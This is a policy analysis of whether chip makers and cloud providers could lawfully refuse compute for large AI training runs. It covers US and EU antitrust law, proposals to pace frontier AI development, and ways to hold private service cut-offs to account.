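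The US government has more power over existing contracts. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains that officials can use the Defense Production Act to give a contract a priority rating, which puts it ahead of unrated ones. In theory, they could order unlicensed companies to put other work before dangerous training runs. The institute considers such an aggressive use of the law unlikely.

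### How companies outside the agreement would respond

A developer that Amazon turned away would offer the job to SpaceX, Oracle or CoreWeave, probably at a higher price. These companies would have to weigh that income against the risk of losing Nvidia's chips. AMD, which is outside the agreement, would have a strong reason to supply anyone Nvidia refused, but in late 2025 it shipped only about a thirteenth as much AI computing power as Nvidia. In the longer run, OpenAI and Anthropic would have more reason to build their own data centres.

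Chinese developers would not need the reviewer's approval to use chips they already have. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, puts the American lead at about four to eight months. But it estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms. A review of a few weeks would reduce the lead much less than a halt would.

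That estimate assumes that all American developers stop. The suppliers' limit could delay OpenAI and Anthropic while Meta and SpaceX continued, and Chinese companies could then copy from Meta's or SpaceX's newer models. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* similarly says of coordinated restrictions on releasing models that access to any one of several comparable models could be enough for a Chinese laboratory to train its own on that model's answers.

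### Refusing alone and refusing together

American law would treat four separate refusals very differently from one agreement to refuse. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court confirmed that a seller may generally choose its customers, as long as it is not trying to create or maintain a monopoly. Amazon, with about a quarter of the cloud market, could probably announce on its own that it would not host unreviewed training runs under new contracts. Nvidia would need to be more careful because of its much larger share of its own market, but American courts rarely force even a monopolist to supply a customer.

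Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies once competitors agree on a restriction. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most such agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Courts condemn some agreements "per se", without considering the justification, and a standard example is an agreement to limit output. Felstead was writing about developers that agree to stop training, but the three clouds also compete with one another, and their agreement would restrict how much computing power they sold for large runs.

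It would also be a group boycott, in which competitors jointly refuse to deal with someone. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer complained that gas companies would not supply gas for its heaters because the heaters lacked an industry association's seal of approval. The association tested heaters for safety, among other things, but the manufacturer alleged that its competitors influenced the results. The Supreme Court ruled that the alleged conduct, if proven, would violate the Sherman Act. Cloud companies withholding chips from an unapproved training run would look uncomfortably similar, especially if Google helped choose the reviewer.

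Courts have since become slower to condemn boycotts. Under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), courts mainly reserve per se treatment for boycotts by companies that have market power or control something competitors need. The four suppliers might well fit that description. Their legal risk would be lower if the reviewer were independent of them, published its criteria and treated their own models the same as everyone else's.

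#### Whether safety is a defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial, and a court may not decide otherwise for a particular industry. Suppliers would similarly be arguing that they should restrain competition to train larger models because it is dangerous.

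They could reply that the harm is different in kind. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in the transaction. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, goes further in Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, arguing that agreements to prevent catastrophic risks ultimately increase output and that the law protects them as "ancillary restraints", restrictions that a legitimate joint project needs. His argument would be more convincing if the suppliers ran a real testing programme and needed the limit to make it work. In a related criticism, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says the developers should have emphasised joint safety protocols and presented slower releases as merely a consequence.

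Felstead thinks coordinated pausing would be easier to defend if each developer signed a separate contract with the same auditor instead of agreeing directly with the others. The auditor would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Suppliers could sign similar contracts. But he warns that the contracts would still work much like a joint restriction, and that the commitments, notification and penalties that make a pause effective are also evidence of an agreement. Successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so a company's lawyers may advise against joining even if the company would probably win a lawsuit.

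#### European law

EU law makes a similar division. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements, and Article 102 covers a dominant company acting alone. An agreement that restricts competition can still be legal under Article 101(3) if it brings benefits such as better products, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. The suppliers would have to show that their review made AI services safer for customers and that less drastic measures would not have worked.

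European courts have also accepted some restrictions that serve a legitimate public aim. In *Wouters* (2002), they let the Dutch bar ban partnerships between lawyers and accountants to protect lawyers' independence. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that this exception does not cover agreements whose object is to restrict competition. Authorities often put collective boycotts in that category.

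Nvidia might face legal trouble under Article 102 even if it acted alone. In 1991 a European court rejected the nail-gun maker Hilti's argument that it had kept competitors' nails out of its tools for safety reasons. The court said that a dominant company should leave products it considers dangerous to the authorities. Nvidia could reply that no European authority reviews training runs before they start, whereas Britain already had product safety laws that Hilti could have used.

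A joint standard can also discourage companies from exceeding it. Clubic notes that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaning exhaust gases and then agreed not to exceed the legal requirements. Suppliers that agreed to require one particular review, and no stricter one, would take a similar risk.

### What the calls to slow AI asked of suppliers

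The 2026 calls were addressed to governments and AI developers. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for a deliberate slowdown (Fortune, 2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as the blogger Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

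Dario Amodei went further in September with his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the essay's three steps. Developers would first give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and development limits, possibly including limits on computing power for training. Finally, governments would extend the arrangement worldwide. Amodei acknowledged that the second step might need government mediation or an antitrust waiver.

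All three steps concern developers and governments. Google and SpaceX are also major suppliers, but nobody seems to have asked them to refuse customers that do not take part. Earlier, Al Ramiah and colleagues did call on chip makers, along with governments and developers, to start planning for a "Compute Pause Button". They argue that it needs technical controls, tracking of chips and legal rules, and would fail if any one were missing. The four suppliers could provide the technical controls and the tracking, but not the legal rules.

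The AI Futures Project's plan is the most detailed, and it relies on the federal government. It offers four options:

- a temporary pause, enforced for example by requiring developers to spend all their computing power on serving customers;
- minimum shares of computing power for outside customers (such as 70%) and for safety research that the developer publishes (such as 25%);
- a rule that developers may automate their AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine;
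- a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would estimate for each company.

The second option leaves 5% for making models more capable. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, that would have been about 87,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach the suppliers' threshold in:

2.93 million ÷ 87,000 ≈ 34 days

The AI Futures Project's proposal would therefore slow a developer's research as a whole but still allow individual runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The suppliers' limit would block those runs without slowing the research as a whole, since a developer could use all its chips for runs just below the threshold.

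Under the plan, auditors inside the developers would enforce the shares, and cloud companies and chip makers would have no role. The plan mentions that the supply of computing power could also be regulated, but does not include this among its four options. Cloud companies could still help the auditors tell training from inference.

### Guidance and immunity

Neither the Justice Department nor the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share enforcement of federal antitrust law, appears to have approved this kind of coordination. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in late 2024. The Justice Department has since announced a joint inquiry with the FTC into whether to issue new ones.

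Officials were sceptical of an antitrust exemption for AI. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, then leading the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law allowed enough cooperation on safety and offered to meet any laboratory with concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that his department was considering guidance, possibly modelled on a 2014 statement about sharing information on cyberattacks. That statement concerned technical warnings, so a similar one might not cover an agreement to withhold chips.

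Outside experts were divided mainly over guidance. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reported that most of the antitrust specialists it had asked opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance. Some suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a company's planned arrangement. The suppliers could ask for one before adopting their limit. Just Security objects that these reviews often take months, and that the agencies' views do not prevent private lawsuits or claims under state law.

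On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his essay, AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google over an alleged agreement to slow development, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The complaint relies on Amodei's call for coordination and other executives' public support for it. Endorsing an idea is weak evidence of an agreement, but plaintiffs could easily prove an agreement if four suppliers signed a written limit.

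#### The Senate bill

A U.S. Senate bill introduced in July, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would provide the protection that guidance can't. It would create an antitrust exemption for agreements that delay or limit AI training to reduce certain security risks, including weapons development, loss of control over an AI system, and theft by China. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing beforehand.

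The exemption covers any "non-Federal entities", not only developers, so four suppliers could apparently use it. It is less clear whether they could organise a boycott. The sponsor's summary, Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), lists boycotts among the things the bill does not protect. But the bill itself excludes boycotts only in the section on sharing information, not in the one on limiting training.

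The suppliers would also have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of their action had another purpose, which would be hard for Google when the limit held back its competitor Anthropic. Their notice would have to describe a specific risk, but a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP applies to every run above that size, whatever the model might do. A court could also stop them if the government showed that the limit was likely to increase the risks overall, for example by moving training to less careful companies.

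Google supports the bill, and Just Security published a defence of it by two people who had advised its sponsors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) argues against an exemption and calls the industry's request "a ruse". Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, also objects, saying that a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver.

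Another route is Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has approved for national defence. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this could cover an agreed pace for increasing the size of training runs. Suppliers would need a president who wanted the limit, and they would first have to confirm that the section was still in force, because the Act was due to expire in September 2025 when the institute wrote.

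### Acting first or waiting for a law

Speed is the best reason for suppliers to act without waiting for Congress. The 2014 statement on cyberattacks took 20 months to become law, according to Just Security. Felstead cites the evaluation group METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. If that continued, AI could complete tasks 32 times longer after 20 months. Cloud companies could add a review to new contracts much sooner. Because chips are so scarce, they could rent the capacity to someone else if a developer refused the review, so the rule might cost them little.

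Suppliers could start without an agreement. Amazon could adopt the limit alone, and Microsoft could later decide to follow. This would avoid most of the antitrust risk if the companies really did decide separately. It would also show whether reviewers could do the work before a government made it compulsory. But a developer refused by one cloud company could train elsewhere in the meantime, much as Anthropic has said that a laboratory pausing alone would mainly change who was in the lead.

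Only a law could close the largest gaps, because it could cover Google's own data centres and the chips Meta and SpaceX already own, and override existing contracts. Felstead adds that a legal duty to stop at a threshold would largely remove the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The AI Futures Project believes the US government could order a slowdown with almost no further preparation. Officials have already acted quickly on finished models. Just Security reports that they imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days.

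Governments can misuse such powers too. The AI Futures Project warns that assessments based on judgement would let officials punish a company they disliked, whereas a limit on computing power would apply equally to every leading developer. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this concern realistic. The concern is a reason to set a simple numerical limit in law, but it does not make competing suppliers better judges of one another's customers.

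Suppliers would still do much of the enforcement. In Belfield's proposal, developers notify the government before a large run, data centres provide anonymised usage reports, and companies that refuse oversight may not accumulate the chips they need. Amazon and Nvidia might turn away the same customers as under their own agreement, but they would be legally required to, as would Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX.

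## How private limits can be held to account

Until a law sets out whom suppliers must turn away, they decide for themselves, and some explain their decisions much better than others. The table compares eight cases from the point of view of the company each limit affected. In Cloudflare's case, that is the AI company running the crawler, not the website owner.

| Case | Public rule? | Notice and reasons | Appeal to the supplier | Outside review | Could the company go elsewhere? |
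|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's mining limiter | Yes, but not how it detected mining | Announced before the cards went on sale, with a reason | None known | None known | Yes, to cards without the limit |
| Nvidia's white list and 51% rule | No | By word of mouth for the 51% rule; no public reasons | None known | None known | Hardly, for the most powerful chips |
| Microsoft and the Israeli military unit | Yes | Reasons, and a chance to explain | Informal | A law firm that Microsoft hired | Yes, apparently within days |
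| SpaceX's harm condition | Only a post by Musk | Unknown; ordinary termination needs 90 days' notice and no reason | None known | Possibly a court | Only over months |
| Cloudflare's crawler rules | Yes | Published reasons; 11 weeks' notice of the 2026 plan | Operators can apply for a better status | None known | Often, to copies of the same text |
| WhatsApp's chatbot ban | Yes | Reasons, and three months' notice for existing chatbots | None known | Competition authorities and courts | Yes, to apps and websites, at a cost |
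| Apple's threat to remove Grok | Yes | Yes, in private | A board within Apple | None known | Partly, to the web and Android |
| OpenAI's planned cut-off of Cursor | No | Published reasons and 11 weeks' notice | By negotiation | None known | Yes, to other developers' models |

### Written rules and personal decisions

A published rule gives outsiders something to challenge. Italy's competition authority added Meta's chatbot ban to an existing case 41 days after Meta published the text. Nvidia's unwritten 51% rule is much harder to contest, because a neocloud can't be sure how Nvidia measures the share.

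A written rule can still be unfair. Meta's terms let Meta decide at its "sole discretion" which companies count as AI providers. Apple had public rules against sexual material, but it gave Grok time to improve while removing many smaller apps. Musk's condition, which leaves "harm" undefined, protects Anthropic even less.

The customers with the fewest alternatives also had the fewest safeguards. Microsoft heard out a customer that could move its data within days, while Nvidia gave no public reasons to buyers that had almost no other source of advanced chips. Scarcity probably contributes to this, but the pattern rests on only eight cases, all of which became public. Suppliers may have handled unpublicized refusals worse.

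WhatsApp is the only case in which an outside body reversed the supplier's decision. Competition authorities could step in because Meta was excluding rivals to its own assistant. A university that lost its cloud account because its biology research looked dangerous would have no obvious authority to complain to.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

Social media companies faced similar complaints earlier. In 2018 civil liberties organisations and academics published the Santa Clara Principles, which ask these companies to report how much they remove, tell users why, and let them appeal. The EU's Digital Services Act made parts of this compulsory, including some for cloud companies. A cloud company must give reasons if it suspends a customer because of illegal content or content that breaks its terms. App stores must also handle complaints, and a developer can take a dispute to an independent body,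 whose decisions are not binding. Cloud customers generally get only the reasons, and may not get those if the provider ends a contract to free up chips.

Critics doubt that disclosure duties achieve much. AEI's *Should Platforms Be Treated as Common Carriers?*, which is about social media, argues that "elaborate disclosure requirements serve little purpose" and prefers a ban on discrimination. The WhatsApp case partly supports this view, since WhatsApp's publication of its own ban did nothing for OpenAI until regulators intervened. But regulators could intervene early because they had a published text to examine.

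Notice also carries a risk. A customer that rents 10,000 H100s and keeps them for AWS's standard 30 days' notice could still perform:

10,000 × 86,400 × 30 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is enough to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk. In an emergency, a provider would therefore need to suspend the customer first and explain why afterwards.

### Independent review

Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate the Israeli unit's use of Azure, but it chose the firm and published only a short summary. Companies can give outsiders more power, as Meta did with its Oversight Board, which began work in 2020 and can overrule the company's decisions on individual Facebook and Instagram posts.

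Arbitration, in which a private judge settles the dispute, might suit large computing contracts better. Under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, an emergency arbitrator normally issues an order within 15 days of receiving the file. If SpaceX tried to reclaim Anthropic's chips immediately, the arbitrator could order it to keep the machines running during the dispute. A developer might also show a neutral reviewer files that it would never show a competitor, which would help because providers have difficulty seeing what their customers do.

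The arbitrator would apply the contract, however, and a clause that leaves "harm" undefined would offer little guidance. Arbitration is also usually confidential, so other customers would not learn how the supplier interprets its rules.

### A duty to serve on equal terms

English common law required carriers, innkeepers and warehouse owners to serve customers without discrimination, and American law later placed similar duties on railways and telephone companies. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, want to extend this tradition to AI. They propose rules against discrimination, rules that make services work together, and a public cloud. They also support rules to stop a company from owning businesses at several stages of the supply chain, but would not yet separate chip makers from cloud companies, because combining the two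 may have technical benefits. Ramzanali (2026), in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, similarly calls cloud computing "an essential utility" that policymakers have failed to regulate.

American competition law already has a version of this duty, the essential-facilities doctrine. A company that was refused access must show that a monopolist controls the facility, that competitors can't feasibly build their own, that the monopolist denied them access, and that it could have provided it. A neocloud that Nvidia dropped during a shortage would have trouble with the last condition, since Nvidia could reply that it had no chips to spare. The doctrine is also usually framed around competitors, so the neocloud would have to compete with Nvidia to fit it. In 2004 the Supreme Court declined to either recognise or reject the doctrine.

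Narechania and Sitaraman prefer rules that apply in advance. Lawsuits come years after the harm, and companies in this industry depend on one another too much to sue readily. A neocloud that sued Nvidia, for example, would still need Nvidia's chips.

The main economic objection is that companies will invest less if they must share what they build. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that similar rules for internet networks helped websites and online services flourish. That precedent suits networks with spare capacity better than it suits chips, which are scarce. Suppose customers order 10 million chips and Nvidia can supply 6 million. It could fill 60% of every order, which would reward customers for ordering more than they need, or hold an auction, which would favour the richest. A regulator would have to decide which counts as equal treatment.

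### The right to leave under the EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier for customers to leave a cloud provider. A customer in the EU has to give at most two months' notice, and the provider must normally complete the move within another 30 days. If that is technically impossible, the provider can take up to seven months but must justify the delay. From 12 January 2027, providers cannot charge for the switch, including for transferring the data. According to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*, AWS has pointed to the Act's duties to argue against further regulation.

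The ban on fees will help companies with large archives more than AI developers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes. At an illustrative five cents a gigabyte, transferring it would cost:

2,000 × $0.05 = $100

Even an archive of 8,000 terabytes, the reported size of Unit 8200's, would cost only $400,000, far less than the $43 million chip rental in the earlier example.

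A developer's main difficulty in switching providers is finding one with thousands of available chips. The developer may also have to rewrite software designed for Google's or Amazon's own chips. The Data Act requires the old provider to cooperate, but it does not require a new one to reserve capacity. It also does not stop a provider from ending the contract.

### EU and UK action on Amazon and Microsoft

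The European Commission wants to go further with the Digital Markets Act, which imposes special legal duties on "gatekeepers". It announced in June that AWS and Azure should probably be classed as gatekeepers (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). Neither meets the Act's numerical thresholds, which include 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission relied instead on their size, the difficulty of leaving them, and the influence of AI tools on customers' choice of cloud. According to TechRadar, AWS has 30% of the European market and Azure has 25%.

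The Commission had not announced a final decision by early December 2026. The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny under EU's tech* had reported that the decision was due in November but could slip. On 2 December, Reuters reported, citing two people, that the Commission had finished its investigation and planned to designate both services. IT之家's *路透社：亚马逊 / 微软最赚钱的云业务在欧洲恐将列入“守门人”，面临最严监管*, which relays the Reuters report, adds that the Commission might impose extra conditions. The companies would have six months to comply, so a December decision would take full effect in June 2027.

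Designation would not oblige AWS to accept every customer, because the Act's requirement for fair and non-discriminatory access covers app stores, search engines and social networks, but not clouds. A separate investigation into whether the Act's duties suit the cloud sector could lead to new ones. One existing duty would already protect a European developer that rents from Microsoft, since a designated provider may not use business customers' private data to compete with them. Google's cloud is not part of the case.

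Britain has relied on persuasion with large cloud providers. In July 2025 an inquiry by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recommended investigating Amazon and Microsoft under the CMA's newer digital powers. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions around* notes that the inquiry could have imposed remedies itself. In March 2026 the CMA instead accepted promises from the two companies, which Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* describes as non-binding.

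The promises have had some effect. In October the CMA reported that the two companies had scrapped data transfer fees for customers who switch provider and had begun connecting their data centres with rivals', starting with Google's. It wants further changes, will report again in spring 2027, and may still open a formal investigation. The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip* reports that Microsoft welcomed what it called the CMA's acknowledgement that its cloud position "does not justify" designation. That goes beyond what the CMA said. The CMA also proposed designating Microsoft as having strategic market status in business software, with a final decision due by February 2027, and would examine how its licences affect customers' choice of cloud provider.

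British customers got lower fees sooner than they could have through a designation, but the CMA can't fine a company for breaking a voluntary promise. Both authorities are mainly concerned with customers who want to leave, so a customer whose provider wants to drop it would gain little from either approach.

### Turning discretion into an obligation

Governments could also tell providers when they must refuse service. Heim and colleagues suggest, for example, that cloud companies deny computing power to developers that lack a required licence. The government would then be responsible for the criteria, and a developer could challenge them in court, as Anthropic challenged the Pentagon. Heim and colleagues warn that other countries would need similar rules, or developers would move to the least strict country.

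A government can force cloud providers to close customers' accounts with little explanation. The Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 rule would have given it this power over foreign customers' accounts. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected other governments to worry that they would not understand how officials made these decisions. They also doubted that the information cloud companies collected would be enough for officials to judge the risks.

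When American banks report a customer as suspicious, they are not allowed to tell the customer, because a warning could help a criminal. Some banks also close the accounts of whole groups, such as money-transfer firms, when checking each customer costs more than the bank earns from it. Sellers of Nvidia chips apparently did something similar when they refused every neocloud with Chinese tenants. A legal duty would need penalties for careless refusals as well as careless sales, or providers would protect themselves by refusing too often.

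### Equal treatment and dangerous customers

A strict duty to serve everyone would have stopped Meta from banning rival chatbots. It could also force a cloud company to rent 10,000 chips to a group it suspected of designing a pathogen, unless it could prove the group was breaking the law.

Traditional carriers could refuse dangerous goods, and the authorities expected them to watch for illegal goods. In 2013 the delivery company UPS agreed to forfeit $40 million in payments from illicit online pharmacies. Such policing by carriers depends on a law that defines what is illegal. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's AI law requires developers to get permission before training. A duty to serve every lawful customer would therefore remove a private safeguard before there was a public one to replace it.

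Equal treatment is a less demanding duty. It lets a supplier ban a use as long as the ban applies to everyone, including its own staff. Microsoft could keep its ban on mass surveillance. Anthropic could keep Claude out of fully autonomous weapons if it refused every other military too. The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful use", by contrast, resembled a duty to serve without conditions. Meta's ban would violate the equal treatment duty because it exempted Meta AI. Google could require a safety review for large training runs, but only if Google DeepMind had to pass the same review.

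This favours default limits over cut-offs aimed at one company. Its weakness is that a supplier can't write a rule in advance for every danger. It would need an emergency power to suspend a customer, with a reviewer deciding within, say, 15 days whether the suspension was justified. If it was not, the provider could refund the rent for that period. For 10,000 H100s at $2 an hour, the refund would be:

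10,000 × 24 × 15 × $2 = $7.2 million

An independent cloud company would hesitate to risk that much on a weak suspicion, but a provider with its own model might not, because it could gain from weakening a rival. If that gain is $0.5 billion a year, as in the earlier example of a cloud company refusing a competitor, a 15-day suspension is worth about $20 million to the provider. Such a provider should have to pay for the rival's lost business too, or get the reviewer's consent before suspending the rival.

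### Customers abroad

In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara. India had not adopted those sanctions, and Nayara said it had paid for its licences and received no warning. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

Some countries have more influence over suppliers than others. Meta readmitted rival chatbots for users in Türkiye after the authorities there ordered it to, but it still bans them for users in India. A small country that threatens a supplier with penalties may lose the service.

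Foreign customers have even less influence over the US government. Malaysian neoclouds can submit comments on the November 2026 export rule, but they can't vote for the officials who will read them. French AI experts warned President Macron that earlier US plans for checking cloud customers could "reinforce American dominance", according to Allison and Triolo.

Allison and Triolo suggest that developers report large training runs to their own governments, which would share selected information with one another. Cloud companies would confirm that a developer had filed a report, without routinely sending details to Washington. This would ease worries about American access to trade secrets. Including China would be difficult, and the US government could still order an American provider to drop a foreign customer.

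Some governments may prefer to build their own data centres. That would protect their developers from limits set by cloud companies, but not from those set by chip makers or American export law. If Brazil built a national cloud with Nvidia's advanced chips, it would still need a US licence to import them.
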